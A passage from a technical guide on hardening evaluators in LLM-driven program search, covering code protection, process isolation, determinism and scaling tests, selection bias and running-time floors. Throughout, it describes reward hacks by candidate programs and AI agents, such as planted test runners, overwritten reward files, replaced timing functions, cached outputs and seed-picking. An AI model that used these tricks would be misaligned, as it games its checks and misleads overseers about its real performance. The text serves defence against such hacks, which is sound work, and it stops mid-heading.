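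A syntax-tree comparison makes sense when the model returns a whole file instead of an edit, because models often reword comments or tidy the layout, and the comparison ignores those changes. But some comments affect other tools. For example, a comment can suppress a finding in Ma and colleagues' screen, and a tree comparison would not detect it if a candidate added one to protected code.

Many text-difference tools have an option to ignore whitespace, which is unsafe for Python because indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or a condition. For example, indenting a line that rejects bad packings could make it run only in some cases. Comparing syntax trees reveals that change, because the line moves to a different branch of the tree.

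### Marker errors and unexpected files

If a marker is missing, the checker cannot identify where the evolved block begins or ends. A poorly written checker might then compare nothing and pass the candidate, so it is safer to reject any candidate with a missing marker.

If a checker removes every marked region before comparing files, a candidate could hide new code in the protected part of the file by putting its own pair of markers around it. Some seed programs have several evolved blocks, so for those the checker should require the same number of blocks as the trusted copy and compare each stretch of protected code between the blocks.

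A candidate can also move a marker so that the block includes a protected line. The checker catches this only if it locates the block separately in each copy. It then removes the line from the candidate but not from the trusted copy, so the comparison reports the line as missing. Marker text inside a string can also cause errors, because the checker and the search system might end the block at different places. The simplest rule is to forbid marker text inside the block.

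Even correct markers protect only the code that the user left outside them. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), a language model placed the markers in a program that divides maps into regions. It put the partitioning method inside the block and left the data loader, the class that computes the metrics and the code that runs each dataset outside it. This division was sensible, but it is a single example, and a person should check where a model places the markers before a long search.

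Protecting an import line does not limit the evolved code to that import. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* suggests declaring a required library outside the block, but notes that the evolved code can still import other modules from that library. Any restriction on imports therefore has to be part of the screen.

Comparing known files can also miss a new one. When a Python program imports a module by name, Python searches a list of folders in order and loads the first match. If a new file in an earlier folder has the same name as a trusted module, Python can load it instead, even though the trusted file is unchanged. In *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming projects, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) demonstrated the same problem in Java by attacking early versions of their own evaluators. In one attack, they planted a class that had the standard test runner's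 name and reported every test as passing. They fixed this by putting the evaluator's own test runner first in the search order.

Some files take effect without being imported. For example, the Python test runner pytest automatically loads files called `conftest.py`, which can change how it runs tests or reports results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes these files as one of the three known hacks it checks for. To catch new files, the evaluator can keep a list of every permitted path with its hash and reject anything else in the folder. This matters most when the search uses coding agents with file access, because a candidate from an ordinary model call is only text and cannot create a file until it runs.

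### Rebuilding from a clean copy

A stronger design avoids the need for a comparison by having the evaluator extract the evolved block, discard the rest of the candidate and insert the block into its own clean copy of the program. This removes any edit to protected code before the program runs. In the circle-packing example, the tolerance would return to 10⁻⁹ even if nobody noticed the change.

LLM4AD, a toolkit for designing algorithms with language models, trims the model's reply to the body of one function and places it in a template program, as described in *LLM and SampleTrimmer*. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with GPU code. Its tasks come from real changes to AI software, and each generated kernel replaces the original one in a prepared copy of that software.

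The evaluator still has to extract the block correctly. If the block should be a function body, for example, its text might end the function early and continue with code outside it. The evaluator can catch this by parsing the rebuilt program and checking that its overall structure matches the template. The rule against marker text inside the block still applies.

Rebuilding also means that the score applies to the rebuilt program rather than the one the model submitted. If the model edited a protected helper function for a legitimate reason, the candidate may fail once the evaluator restores the original. The evaluator should tell the model that the edit was discarded, or the model may keep trying to repair the wrong part. The search should also store the rebuilt program in its database, because otherwise later candidates will inherit protected code that was not used in scoring.

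When the candidate is a whole project, the evaluator can start from a clean environment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the system tested each submitted patch in a separate environment, so changes to the model's working environment did not directly carry over. Zeng and colleagues also rebuild each program from its source code and ignore any compiled files the agent left.

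### When the source is unchanged but the behavior is not

Code inside the evolved block can change what protected code does without altering its text. In Python, a function's name refers to an object in memory, and a running program can make that name refer to a different object. If the evaluator and the candidate share a process, the candidate can use this technique, called monkey-patching, to replace a trusted function. The source on disk stays the same, so text, hash and tree comparisons all pass, even if the program is rebuilt from a clean copy.

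Google's tutorial says that the model cannot change how a candidate is scored because everything outside the markers stays frozen. The tutorial runs candidates with Python's `exec` and calls this a sandbox, but `exec` runs code in the current process and provides no isolation by itself. Unless the evaluator adds isolation, a candidate could change how it is scored while it runs, even if the source outside the markers is unchanged.

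Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report in *SOL-ExecBench* that some AI agents' submissions to an Nvidia benchmark for GPU code replaced the functions that measured their running time. To detect this, the benchmark records the memory addresses of critical timing functions before a submission runs and checks them again afterwards. If an address has changed, the function's name now refers to a different function.

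A general version of this check is short:

```
before loading the candidate:
    for each critical name:
        saved[name] = the function it refers to now

run the candidate

for each critical name:
    if the name no longer refers to saved[name]:
        return REJECT, name
```

Saving the function itself is safer than saving only its memory address, because Python may reuse an address after it deletes the original object. The evaluator can also call its saved functions directly instead of looking them up by name, so reassigning a name has no effect on those calls.

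This dynamic check has several weaknesses. It covers only the functions on its list, and a trusted function may depend on a helper or a constant that nobody listed. A function can keep its address while its contents change. The check also compares only two moments, so it misses a replacement that the candidate makes and reverses between them. Finally, it runs in the same process as the candidate, so the candidate might be able to alter it.

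In optimization tasks, Zeng and colleagues also confirm that the function they time is the one the library calls. Otherwise, a candidate could include a fast function for timing while the library calls a different one.

### Separating the candidate from the score

Running the candidate in its own process solves much of this problem. The operating system gives each process separate memory, so a candidate that replaces a function changes only its own copy. The evaluator sends the input to the candidate's process, receives an answer and computes the score itself.

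The answer should pass between the processes as plain data, such as a list of numbers. This also blocks programs from returning an object whose equality check always returns true, because the evaluator receives only numbers and uses its own code to compare them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for transferring whole objects, is a poor choice because loading an object from untrusted data can run code.

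Timing is harder to move out of the candidate's process, because an evaluator that times the candidate from outside also measures process startup and data transfer. These can take much longer than a GPU operation that finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process, which stops one submission from affecting the next, and prepare the reference outputs separately. They still check the addresses of the timing functions, presumably because the timing happens in the submission's process.

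Separate processes can still share files. In one attack, Zeng and colleagues left a background process running that overwrote the file containing the reward, and the step passed. In another, a program read the expected outputs directly from disk and passed 62 of 133 test cases. These were deliberate attacks on early evaluators, so they show what a candidate could do but don't indicate how often models produce such candidates.

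The current version of their benchmark runs submitted code as an unprivileged user that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs. The evaluator ends the agent's remaining processes before it computes the reward, and it sends the score through a channel that the agent cannot write to. After each successful attack, the team added a check and tested it against that attack. They also ran the check on the reference solutions to make sure it did not reject legitimate work.

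Making the evaluator's files read-only is a simpler precaution, but a candidate can still read test answers from them. On Unix systems, a file's owner can usually make it writable again, so the files should belong to a different account from the one that runs the candidate.

The evaluator also needs to handle incomplete runs. Another known hack in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* manipulates the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, which by convention is zero for success. An evaluator that checks only this number may accept a run that stopped before its tests finished. Zeng and colleagues give no reward if the build fails, a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or the evaluation exceeds its time limit.

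According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve's customers must arrange these protections themselves, including the evaluator's network, security and access controls. For large workloads, Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* offers a ready-made setup that runs each evaluation as a temporary, isolated job in a container. A container limits what the candidate can reach, but the candidate may still be able to reach the scoring code and the answers if they are in the same container.

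It can be simpler to let the evaluator set anything that must not change. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that help a model answer questions about charts. The evolved code can change the prompt and the formatting of answers, but the component that validates each program sets which model is used and how that model generates text.

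### Hacks that leave protected code alone

A candidate can follow every rule about protected code and still cheat through its output. The KV cache project produced an unusually clear example, because the same hack appeared first in editable code and later in locked code.

In the early runs, the search could edit the function that selects which pieces of text to keep. Two of four runs produced a version that sorted the pieces correctly but left out the final step of keeping only the best ones, so it returned all of them. Both programs scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scores without compression. When the researchers restored the missing step, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

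Comparing protected code could not have caught those two programs, because the selection function was still inside the evolved block. The team later moved the function outside the block, and at iteration 1264 a model removed the same step there. Either comparing the protected code or rebuilding from a clean copy would have worked in that case. Checking that the program kept the permitted number of pieces catches the hack in both places, because it tests the output regardless of which code produced it.

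Candidates can also exploit their inputs. Bérczi kept the simulator and the scoring code fixed, but the early candidates in his search exploited signals that changed with time. In response, he restricted what the ranking function received and required it to return identical outputs for identical inputs.

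## Running a candidate more than once

Bérczi's rule that identical inputs must produce identical outputs is an example of a determinism test. The evaluator runs a candidate more than once on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ. Google Cloud recommends two runs and says this "catches randomness hacking", presumably meaning candidates that guess and sometimes score well.

A repeat run can also use a different random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. A legitimate randomized method may then return a different output, so the evaluator compares scores rather than outputs. A much lower score on the new seed suggests that the first score was partly luck.

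### The procedure

```
determinism_test(candidate, inputs, seed):
    in process A:
        for each input, in the original order:
            first[input] = candidate(copy of input, seed)

    in process B:
        for each input, in a shuffled order:
            second[input] = candidate(copy of input, seed)

    for each input:
        if first[input] differs from second[input]:
            return REJECT, input
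    return PASS
```

The evaluator gives each call its own copy of the input because some programs alter their input, for example by sorting a list in place, and the next run would then start from different data. It also sets the seed again for each call. If it set the seed only once per process, shuffling the inputs would change the random numbers used for each one, and a legitimate candidate could fail.

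The test compares outputs because different guesses can have the same score. A tour and its reverse, for instance, have the same length.

### How often two runs disagree

Suppose a candidate's runs are independent and, on a particular input, each gives output *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Two runs both give output *i* with probability *p*ᵢ², so they agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². Similarly, *k* runs all agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢᵏ.

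If a candidate guesses uniformly among ten outputs, two runs both give any particular output with probability 1/100, so they agree one time in ten. A test that rejects candidates whose runs disagree will reject this one 90% of the time with two runs, 99% with three and 99.9% with four.

The probability that two runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of each output. For ten outputs, this sum is smallest when the candidate guesses uniformly, so a uniform guess is the easiest to catch. If a candidate gives one output 90% of the time and another 10%, two runs agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The evaluator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a difference.

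Two runs are less likely to agree by chance when they are compared on several inputs. If that candidate chooses independently on each of the five maps in Google's tour problem, two runs agree on all five with probability 0.82⁵, or about 37%. For a candidate that guesses uniformly among ten outputs on each map, the probability is one in 100,000. Outputs with many digits, such as the positions of circles, almost never match by chance.

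Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, measured how well repeated runs detect synchronization faults in GPU code. A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once, and if it does not synchronize them properly, its output can depend on which thread finishes first. The team had an agent plant such faults in kernels written for KernelBench problems, which produced 143 faulty kernels that ran. They ran each kernel four times on the same input, compared the results bit for bit, and then added artificial delays to provoke further differences. The test flagged 92 of the 143 kernels, 90 of them without the delays.

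Of the 51 faults the test missed, three were in code that never ran, and 28 never changed the final output. The other 20 were conflicts within a group of 32 threads that advance together, where the tool could not insert a useful delay. The test found 64% of all the planted faults, or 82% after excluding the 31 that could not affect the output. These faults were bugs, so the rates may not apply to reward hacks. Such bugs still matter in program search, because a kernel with one can pass a single correctness test by luck.

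### State kept between calls

The probabilities above assume independent runs, but a candidate can store data in memory during one call and use it in the next. Legitimate programs do this to avoid repeating work. It becomes a problem when the stored data changes the answer or hides how the candidate produced it.

A candidate that guesses once and then repeats its stored guess passes any number of runs in the same process. Running it in a fresh process removes the stored guess. But if every call runs in a fresh process, the evaluator will miss functions that work properly only on their first call. The evaluator should therefore test candidates with repeated calls in one process and with calls in fresh processes.

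| Change between runs | What a different result can reveal |
|---|---|
| Another call in the same process | A counter or other state that affects the answer |
| A fresh process | A stored guess, or a seed taken from the clock at startup |
| A different order of inputs | Answers tied to an input's position in the test |
| A new seed | A score that depends on luck |
| Checking outputs while timing | Work done only during the correctness test |

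Changing the order of the inputs matters when an evaluator always sends them in the same sequence. A candidate for the tour problem could count its calls and return a stored tour for each position. After a shuffle, it would return tours stored for other maps, changing the output for at least one map.

Lin and colleagues saw some GPU submissions that did the required calculation only until they passed a correctness check, and others that reused cached outputs during timing. Their benchmark therefore runs several correctness trials on random inputs and uses a fresh copy of the input for every timed run.

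If all the correctness trials come before timing starts, a candidate may still detect when the checking has ended. A safer method is to save the outputs of some randomly chosen timed runs and check them after the clock stops. Lin and colleagues time 50 runs in each trial. If a candidate returned wrong outputs in half of them, checking five at random would miss all the wrong outputs 2.5% of the time.

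### Why the best score is usually too high

A candidate can rank first by luck even if it contains no reward hack. Suppose a search produces *N* equally good candidates, and each observed score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. The probability that all *N* scores are less than *x* standard deviations above the true score is Φ(*x*)ᴺ, where Φ(*x*) is the probability for a single candidate. The average highest score can be calculated from this distribution.

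A common approximation for how far the highest of *N* measured scores exceeds the true score is *s*√(2 ln *N*), which gives 3.7*s* for 1,000 candidates instead of the correct 3.2*s*. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the approximation holds only for large *N*.

| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best score | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
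| 4 | 1.03*s* | 1.67*s* |
| 16 | 1.77*s* | 2.35*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 3.03*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* | 3.72*s* |
| 10,000 | 3.85*s* | 4.29*s* |

If a randomized tour method's score varies by 1% between runs, the best of 1,000 equally good versions will look about 3.2% better than it is. Running ten times as many candidates adds little to this overestimate. Halving the noise halves the overestimate but takes four times as many runs per candidate. *PhysicsGP*, which used evolved programs to select particle-physics events, describes this trade-off under a fixed computing budget, where small samples allow more candidates but produce winners that do worse on larger samples.

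In real searches, the candidates' true scores also differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of *t*, and the noise is independent, Hu and Tang's formula gives an average overstatement of κ*s*²/√(*s*² + *t*²), where κ is the multiple of *s* in the middle column of the table. Half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real when *t* equals *s*, but only a tenth is real when *t* is a third of *s*.

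Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Much of the noise behind this gap came from the choice of questions, so another run on the same 16 would not have exposed it. Detecting this kind of luck requires new test inputs, because new seeds change only the program's random choices.

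Noise can make selection almost useless. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sets of written instructions for AI agents. When they ran each set once, the better of two scored higher only 49.7% of the time, about chance. The team also showed that useful instructions did exist. As the number of candidates rose from one to 100, the estimated success rate of the best instructions for each task rose from 49.2% to 61.8%. This was only 3 to 4 points above the "equal-quality null", the rate that the same calculation gives if all the candidates are equally good. A similar comparison in program search would show how much of a rise in the best score luck alone could explain.

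An agent can also exploit this noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, let Claude agents submit results to a scoring service without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions stopped such hacks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

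### Scoring the winner again

Running the winner on fresh seeds and replacing its old score with the new one removes the selection bias. The search chose the candidate partly because the old noise was favorable, but that choice has no effect on the new noise, which is zero on average. Averaging the old score with one new score would leave half the bias.

A single fresh score is unbiased, but it still has a standard deviation of *s*. Averaging *m* fresh runs reduces this to *s*/√*m*. Hu and Tang found the same limitation when they scored the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but the typical error was still 5.7 points, down from 15.5.

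Selection bias also returns if the evaluator rescores several finalists and reports the highest new score. With ten equally good finalists, the best average of *m* fresh runs will be about 1.5*s*/√*m* too high. A final set of runs on the chosen candidate, with seeds the search has not used, avoids this.

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) applied these ideas to a language model that tuned programs for training spacecraft controllers. They first ran a fixed baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. After the search, they reran the top few configurations on fresh seeds and reported the new averages. They accepted a result only if its average beat the baseline's by at least two standard deviations and the controller met its safety constraint on every fresh seed. This rule guards well against lucky runs, but it will also reject small, real improvements.

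*AutoScientists* (2026) uses less compute by rerunning a candidate only if its gain over the current best is within a chosen noise band. The candidate must then beat the current best in both runs. Larger gains are accepted at once, which leaves the luckiest scores in a long search unchecked. If the band were two standard deviations wide and the current best's score were accurate, about 23 of 1,000 candidates only as good as the current best would exceed the band by chance and be accepted without a rerun.

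Distinguishing close candidates can take many runs. The standard sample-size formula that Zeng, Lan and colleagues use implies about 16 runs of each candidate to detect a true difference of *s*, and 63 to detect half that difference. These figures are for two candidates chosen in advance, with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate.

Studies agree less about rescoring candidates throughout a search. In *PACE* (2026), a rule that accepted any apparent improvement made 13 to 21 changes to an AI agent per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false improvements. Statistical tests accepted fewer than one change per run. But in Hu and Tang's experiments, stricter acceptance rules did not improve the results of complete runs, and on one task a significance test missed much of the available gain.

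Theoretical results are also mixed. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes evaluating a program once and keeping its score from evaluating it again whenever the algorithm needs the score. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) showed that simple algorithms can do much better without re-evaluation. Re-evaluation can give a good parent a low score, and the algorithm then easily accepts a worse child. If a parent keeps a score that is too high, the algorithm can often find a nearby solution whose true score is that high. This argument fails when noise raises a score above what any honest candidate could reach.

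Averaging too many runs can also slow a search. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that, for one simple algorithm and test problem, increasing the number of evaluations per solution first cut the running time from exponential to polynomial, then made it exponential again. As a compromise, *Half a billion simulations* (2015), which calibrated a geographical model, used one evaluation in every hundred to rescore an earlier solution. These results concern how quickly a search makes progress, not whether its reported score is accurate, so they don't weaken the case for rescoring the final winner.

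When the user wants an object such as a packing, the winning program usually needs no rescoring, because an object found with a lucky seed is still valid.

### Honest candidates that fail the test

Many legitimate programs give different outputs on repeated runs. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so changing the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

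Parallel programs may add numbers in a different order each time they run. On GPUs, the main source of this variation is atomic addition, in which threads add to a shared total as they finish. *RESOLVE* found floating-point atomic addition in only one of its 100 original kernels. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the GPU's scheduler determines the order of atomic additions, while the software and input shapes fix the order of other sums. Both runs should use the same type of GPU, because different architectures may use different kernels for the same calculation (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026).

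One remedy is to replace atomic additions with deterministic operations. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects speed and examines PyTorch's settings for deterministic operation. Another is to allow small numerical differences. Lin and colleagues set their correctness tolerances by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance needed. An evaluator could set a tolerance for repeated runs similarly.

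A loose tolerance can also let bad candidates through. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues used memory-access counts to find two empty kernels that had passed KernelBench's tolerance-based tests. For kernels that should be deterministic, it is better to require exact equality between repeated runs and use a tolerance only when comparing with the reference program.

Tolerances do not help much when a tiny difference changes a decision. If rounding makes a different city appear nearest, the rest of the tour may change completely. Unordered collections can have the same effect. By default, Python changes the order of strings in a set between processes, so a program that breaks ties by taking the first item may return a different tour. The evaluator can fix the setting that controls this order, or the candidate can sort the items first.

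A time limit also makes outputs depend on how busy the machine is. A candidate that improves a packing for 100 seconds will complete fewer steps on a busy machine. For the determinism test, the evaluator can limit the number of steps instead. Jain and Linares excluded reruns whose best training loss was more than twice that of the original run, to avoid counting runs slowed by competition for resources. This filter removes only bad results, so it could also hide a method that sometimes fails. Measuring the machine's load directly would be safer.

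When a candidate uses randomness legitimately, the evaluator should control the seed of every random number generator the candidate may use, since Python's `random` module and numpy have separate generators. If some variation remains, the evaluator can run the candidate on many seeds and compare the distribution of scores with the score the search recorded. Suppose the recorded score is 2.60, but 20 fresh runs average 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The recorded score is more than three standard deviations above that average, so the evaluator should report about 2.50.

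Google Cloud recommends deterministic evaluation with fixed seeds, but a search can overfit to them. If every candidate uses the same seed, the search may favor small changes that happen to work well with that seed's random numbers. The score will then be too high, even though it repeats exactly. A fixed seed is therefore suitable for the determinism test, but the final score should come from seeds the search has never used.

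### Cheats that repeat perfectly

A candidate that returns a stored answer always passes the determinism test. Its output is the same on every run, so that output has probability 1, and the sum of the squared output probabilities is also 1 however many times the evaluator runs it.

A candidate's guesses can be just as repeatable if it sets its own seed and ignores the evaluator's. The candidate will then make the same arbitrary choices in every process and in any order of inputs. The search can try 1,000 seeds and keep the luckiest, and rerunning the winner will reproduce its inflated score. A static check can reject calls that set a seed, but a program can also generate arbitrary-looking numbers with ordinary arithmetic. The evaluator has to change the test inputs to reveal that the score came from luck.

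## Spotting stored answers and skipped work at run time

A candidate that only looks up a stored answer passes any number of repeat runs, but it usually finishes suspiciously fast. Google Cloud recommends checking the evaluation time because a candidate that finishes in microseconds probably hard-coded the answer.

A short run time is suspicious only when it comes with a good score. In the tour problem, a map of 2,000 cities has a distance table with four million entries, which fill 32 MB at eight bytes each. A computer that reads 20 GB a second from memory can read 20 kB in a microsecond, or 2,500 of those entries. A candidate that returns an excellent tour in that time can hardly have found it by examining the map. A candidate that visits the cities in numerical order is just as fast and is legitimate, but its tour will be poor.

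The run-time threshold should depend on the task and the hardware. A fixed threshold of a few microseconds could flag legitimate GPU operations, many of which take only microseconds, and would miss a candidate that skips most of an hour-long calculation but still runs for several minutes. When the search is for an object, stored answers are legitimate, so the evaluator should leave this check out.

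### The running-time floor

The running-time floor is the shortest time in which given hardware could do the required work. A processor has to do arithmetic and move data, and it can do both at once, so the floor is the larger of two times:

```
floor = max( operations / peak compute rate,
             bytes moved / memory bandwidth )
```

This formula comes from the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009. Lin and colleagues use it in SOL-ExecBench to calculate a "speed of light" for each problem.

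Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³, or 1.37 × 10¹¹, operations, because each of the 4096² entries in the result needs about 4096 multiplications and as many additions. Each entry takes two bytes in BF16, so reading the two matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 101 MB.

Nvidia's B200 GPU has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB a second, so moving the data takes at least 13 microseconds. At an illustrative peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the arithmetic takes at least 137 microseconds, which is therefore the minimum run time. A candidate that reports 5 microseconds is below both limits and would have needed 27 times the peak compute rate and a bandwidth of 20 TB a second.

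Other tasks on matrices of the same size have very different floors.

| Task | Arithmetic | Data movement | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | 137 μs | 13 μs | 137 μs |
| Add two matrices | 0.02 μs | 13 μs | 13 μs |
| Copy one matrix | None | 8.4 μs | 8.4 μs |

The byte count should cover only the inputs and the final output. A good kernel can combine several operations and keep the intermediate results on the chip, so a floor that included their traffic would be too high. The compute rate must also match the processor's clock speed during the test. Lin and colleagues lock the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz, which also makes their timings more repeatable.

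Their tool, SOLAR, derives the floor from a problem's PyTorch reference program. It runs the program to record each operation and the shapes of its inputs, then rewrites the operations in an index notation that makes the arithmetic and data traffic easy to count. If SOLAR has no rule for an operation, a language model writes one, and SOLAR compares the rule's results with PyTorch's before saving it. One problem, taken from the model Jamba-Reasoning-3B, multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It moves about 126 MB and needs 427 operations per byte. Moving the data would take 16 microseconds, but the arithmetic raises the floor to about 60 microseconds.

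*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calculates a more detailed floor on run time for Huawei's Ascend 910B2 chip. The chip has six kinds of unit that work at the same time, two for arithmetic and four for moving data. For each way of dividing up the work, the procedure estimates how long every unit would need and keeps the longest time. The floor is the smallest of the times kept. Data movement sets the floor in 63% of the benchmark's 1,060 test cases, so a check that counted only arithmetic would be too lenient in most of them.

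### What stays above the floor

A time above the floor doesn't prove that a candidate did the work. Starting a GPU kernel takes a few microseconds, whatever the kernel does. On the hardware in the example, the floor for multiplying two 256 by 256 matrices is only 0.05 microseconds, so even an empty kernel would take much longer than that. The evaluator needs inputs large enough that the work takes longer than the startup.

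Even for large inputs, the best honest program may be far slower than the floor. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.10) between a solution's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the floor. A solution could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the floor. A candidate that skipped 80% of that solution's work could still take more than twice the floor.

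Whether the check detects a stored result also depends on the task. Suppose a candidate saves its output during the correctness test and copies it during timing. For the matrix product, the copy could take about 10 microseconds, far below the floor of 137 microseconds. For the addition, a copy that reaches 60% of peak bandwidth takes 14 microseconds, just above the floor of 13. For a task that transforms each number in one matrix, computing the result moves as much data as copying it, so the two may take the same time.

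### The scaling test for ordinary code

The hardware formula is of little use for ordinary Python code, because the interpreter spends much more time on its own bookkeeping than on arithmetic. The evaluator can instead measure how the running time grows with the size of the input:

```
scaling_test(candidate, n):
    for size in n, 2n, 4n:
        repeat five times:
            input  = new random input of this size
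            start the clock
            output = candidate(input)
            stop the clock
            check that output is valid
        time[size] = median of the five times

    first  = log2(time[2n] / time[n])
    second = log2(time[4n] / time[2n])
    return first, second
```

The two results are estimates of the power of *n* by which the running time grows. A method that examines every pair of cities takes four times as long when the number of cities doubles, so its value is about 2. The value is 1 if the time is proportional to *n* and 0 if the time doesn't change with *n*.

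This table shows illustrative times for four candidates in the tour problem.

| Candidate | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 2,000 cities | Estimated powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-city method | 20 ms | 80 ms | 320 ms | 2 and 2 |
| Stored tour for each size | 0.001 ms | 0.001 ms | 0.001 ms | 0 and 0 |
| Stored tour for 500 cities, honest method otherwise | 0.001 ms | 80 ms | 320 ms | About 16 and 2 |
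| Search that stops after 100 seconds | 100 s | 100 s | 100 s | 0 and 0 |

The validity check would not reject the stored tours, because any list that visits every city once is a valid tour for any map of that size. The third candidate is extremely fast at the size used in the search and slow at the other two, so the evaluator should look for sudden jumps as well as flat curves. It should also test the sizes on which the search scored the candidate, since the candidate is most likely to have stored answers for those.

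The last candidate is legitimate. Many search methods keep improving a solution until their time runs out, so their running time doesn't show how they scale. For these methods, the evaluator can instead fix the number of steps and measure how long those steps take.

Fixed setup time can also make a legitimate candidate's timing curve look flat. Suppose a method takes 1 millisecond to set up, and its main calculation takes 0.01 milliseconds for 50 cities and grows with the square of the number of cities. Its total times for 50, 100 and 200 cities are 1.01, 1.04 and 1.16 milliseconds. The growth becomes clear only on larger maps. Between 1,600 and 3,200 cities, the time rises from about 11 to 42 milliseconds. If a curve is flat, the evaluator should keep doubling the number of cities before flagging the candidate.

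Running time can also grow with input size when the answer is stored. A candidate that copies a stored tour into a new list takes time proportional to *n*. Reading a table with *n*² entries would take much longer, so it helps to compare the curve with the growth the task seems to require. That comparison depends on knowing which methods are possible, and a program search may find one its user didn't know about.

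### Honest candidates that look too fast

Some problems have a formula that replaces a long calculation. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time takes longer as *n* grows, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer in a few operations. A candidate that uses the formula has a nearly flat run-time curve and is a better solution than the user expected.

A better algorithm can also run faster than the running-time floor, because the operation count used to calculate the floor usually comes from the reference program. One of the KernelBench problems that Tam and colleagues excluded because of an algebraic shortcut multiplies two matrices and adds up each row of the result. If both matrices are 4096 by 4096, the floor for the multiplication is 137 microseconds, as in the earlier example. The shortcut adds up each row of the second matrix before multiplying. It needs only about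 50 million operations, which take almost no time, and reading the two matrices takes 8.4 microseconds. A legitimate candidate could therefore finish in 10 microseconds, 14 times faster than the floor.

The candidate still can't finish in less than the 8.4 microseconds it takes to read the inputs, because every entry in both matrices affects the answer. The data-movement limit is therefore safer than the arithmetic limit when the search might find a new algorithm, especially in searches for faster matrix multiplication, which aim to reduce the number of operations. Strassen's algorithm, published in 1969, multiplies two matrices in blocks using seven smaller products instead of eight. Applied once, it cuts the arithmetic in the example by nearly an eighth and could bring a legitimate program's time below 137 microseconds.

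Even the data-movement limit can fail if the inputs are already in the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory on the chip, because the candidate then doesn't have to fetch them from main memory. Lin and colleagues clear the cache before every timed run by overwriting a 256 MB block of GPU memory. An evaluator that doesn't clear the cache should use the cache's bandwidth to calculate the limit for any data that might be there.

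Some input values also reduce the work needed. A matrix full of zeros is easy to multiply, and data with many repeats can be compressed. SOLAR uses only the inputs' shapes, so it can't account for these savings. Whether they are legitimate depends on the task. Tam and colleagues let candidates specialize in the declared input shapes, number formats and GPU, but not in particular input values, model weights, memory addresses, call counts or random seeds. A method that handles zeros quickly would seem to satisfy this rule as long as it still gives the right answer for every matrix, including those without zeros. Timing the candidate on dense random matrices would show whether its speed depends on the zeros.

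For these reasons, a candidate whose time falls below the floor should be inspected rather than automatically rejected. Lin and colleagues call such a time an "audit signal" that prompts a review of both the floor and the candidate. Gao and colleagues list three possible causes, which are a badly derived floor, an exploit that affects the measurement, and a gap in their model of the chip. They also claim that no real implementation can beat their floor, which holds if the floor is correct, but their own list includes errors in deriving it.

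Until someone has inspected the candidate, its score should not count. Both benchmarks calculate the performance score as

*S* = (*B* − *F*) / ((*T* − *F*) + (*B* − *F*)),

where *T* is the candidate's time, *B* is the time of a baseline program and *F* is the floor. A candidate scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the floor. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the floor is 50. A candidate that reports 5 microseconds would then score 10, and a program search would choose it as a parent over every honest candidate.

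The formula is not always well defined below the floor, although Gao and colleagues, who don't cap the score at 1, say it is. If the baseline takes 80 microseconds and the floor is 50, a reported time of 20 microseconds makes the formula divide by zero, and a time of 10 gives a score of −3. In a program search, the evaluator should therefore withhold the score for times below the floor.

An inspector can begin by recalculating the floor and checking the units, then time the candidate on new data with a clock outside its process. A profiler can then show which kernels ran and how much data they moved. Reading the code takes longer, but the other steps often show where to look.

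### How candidates hide work from the timer

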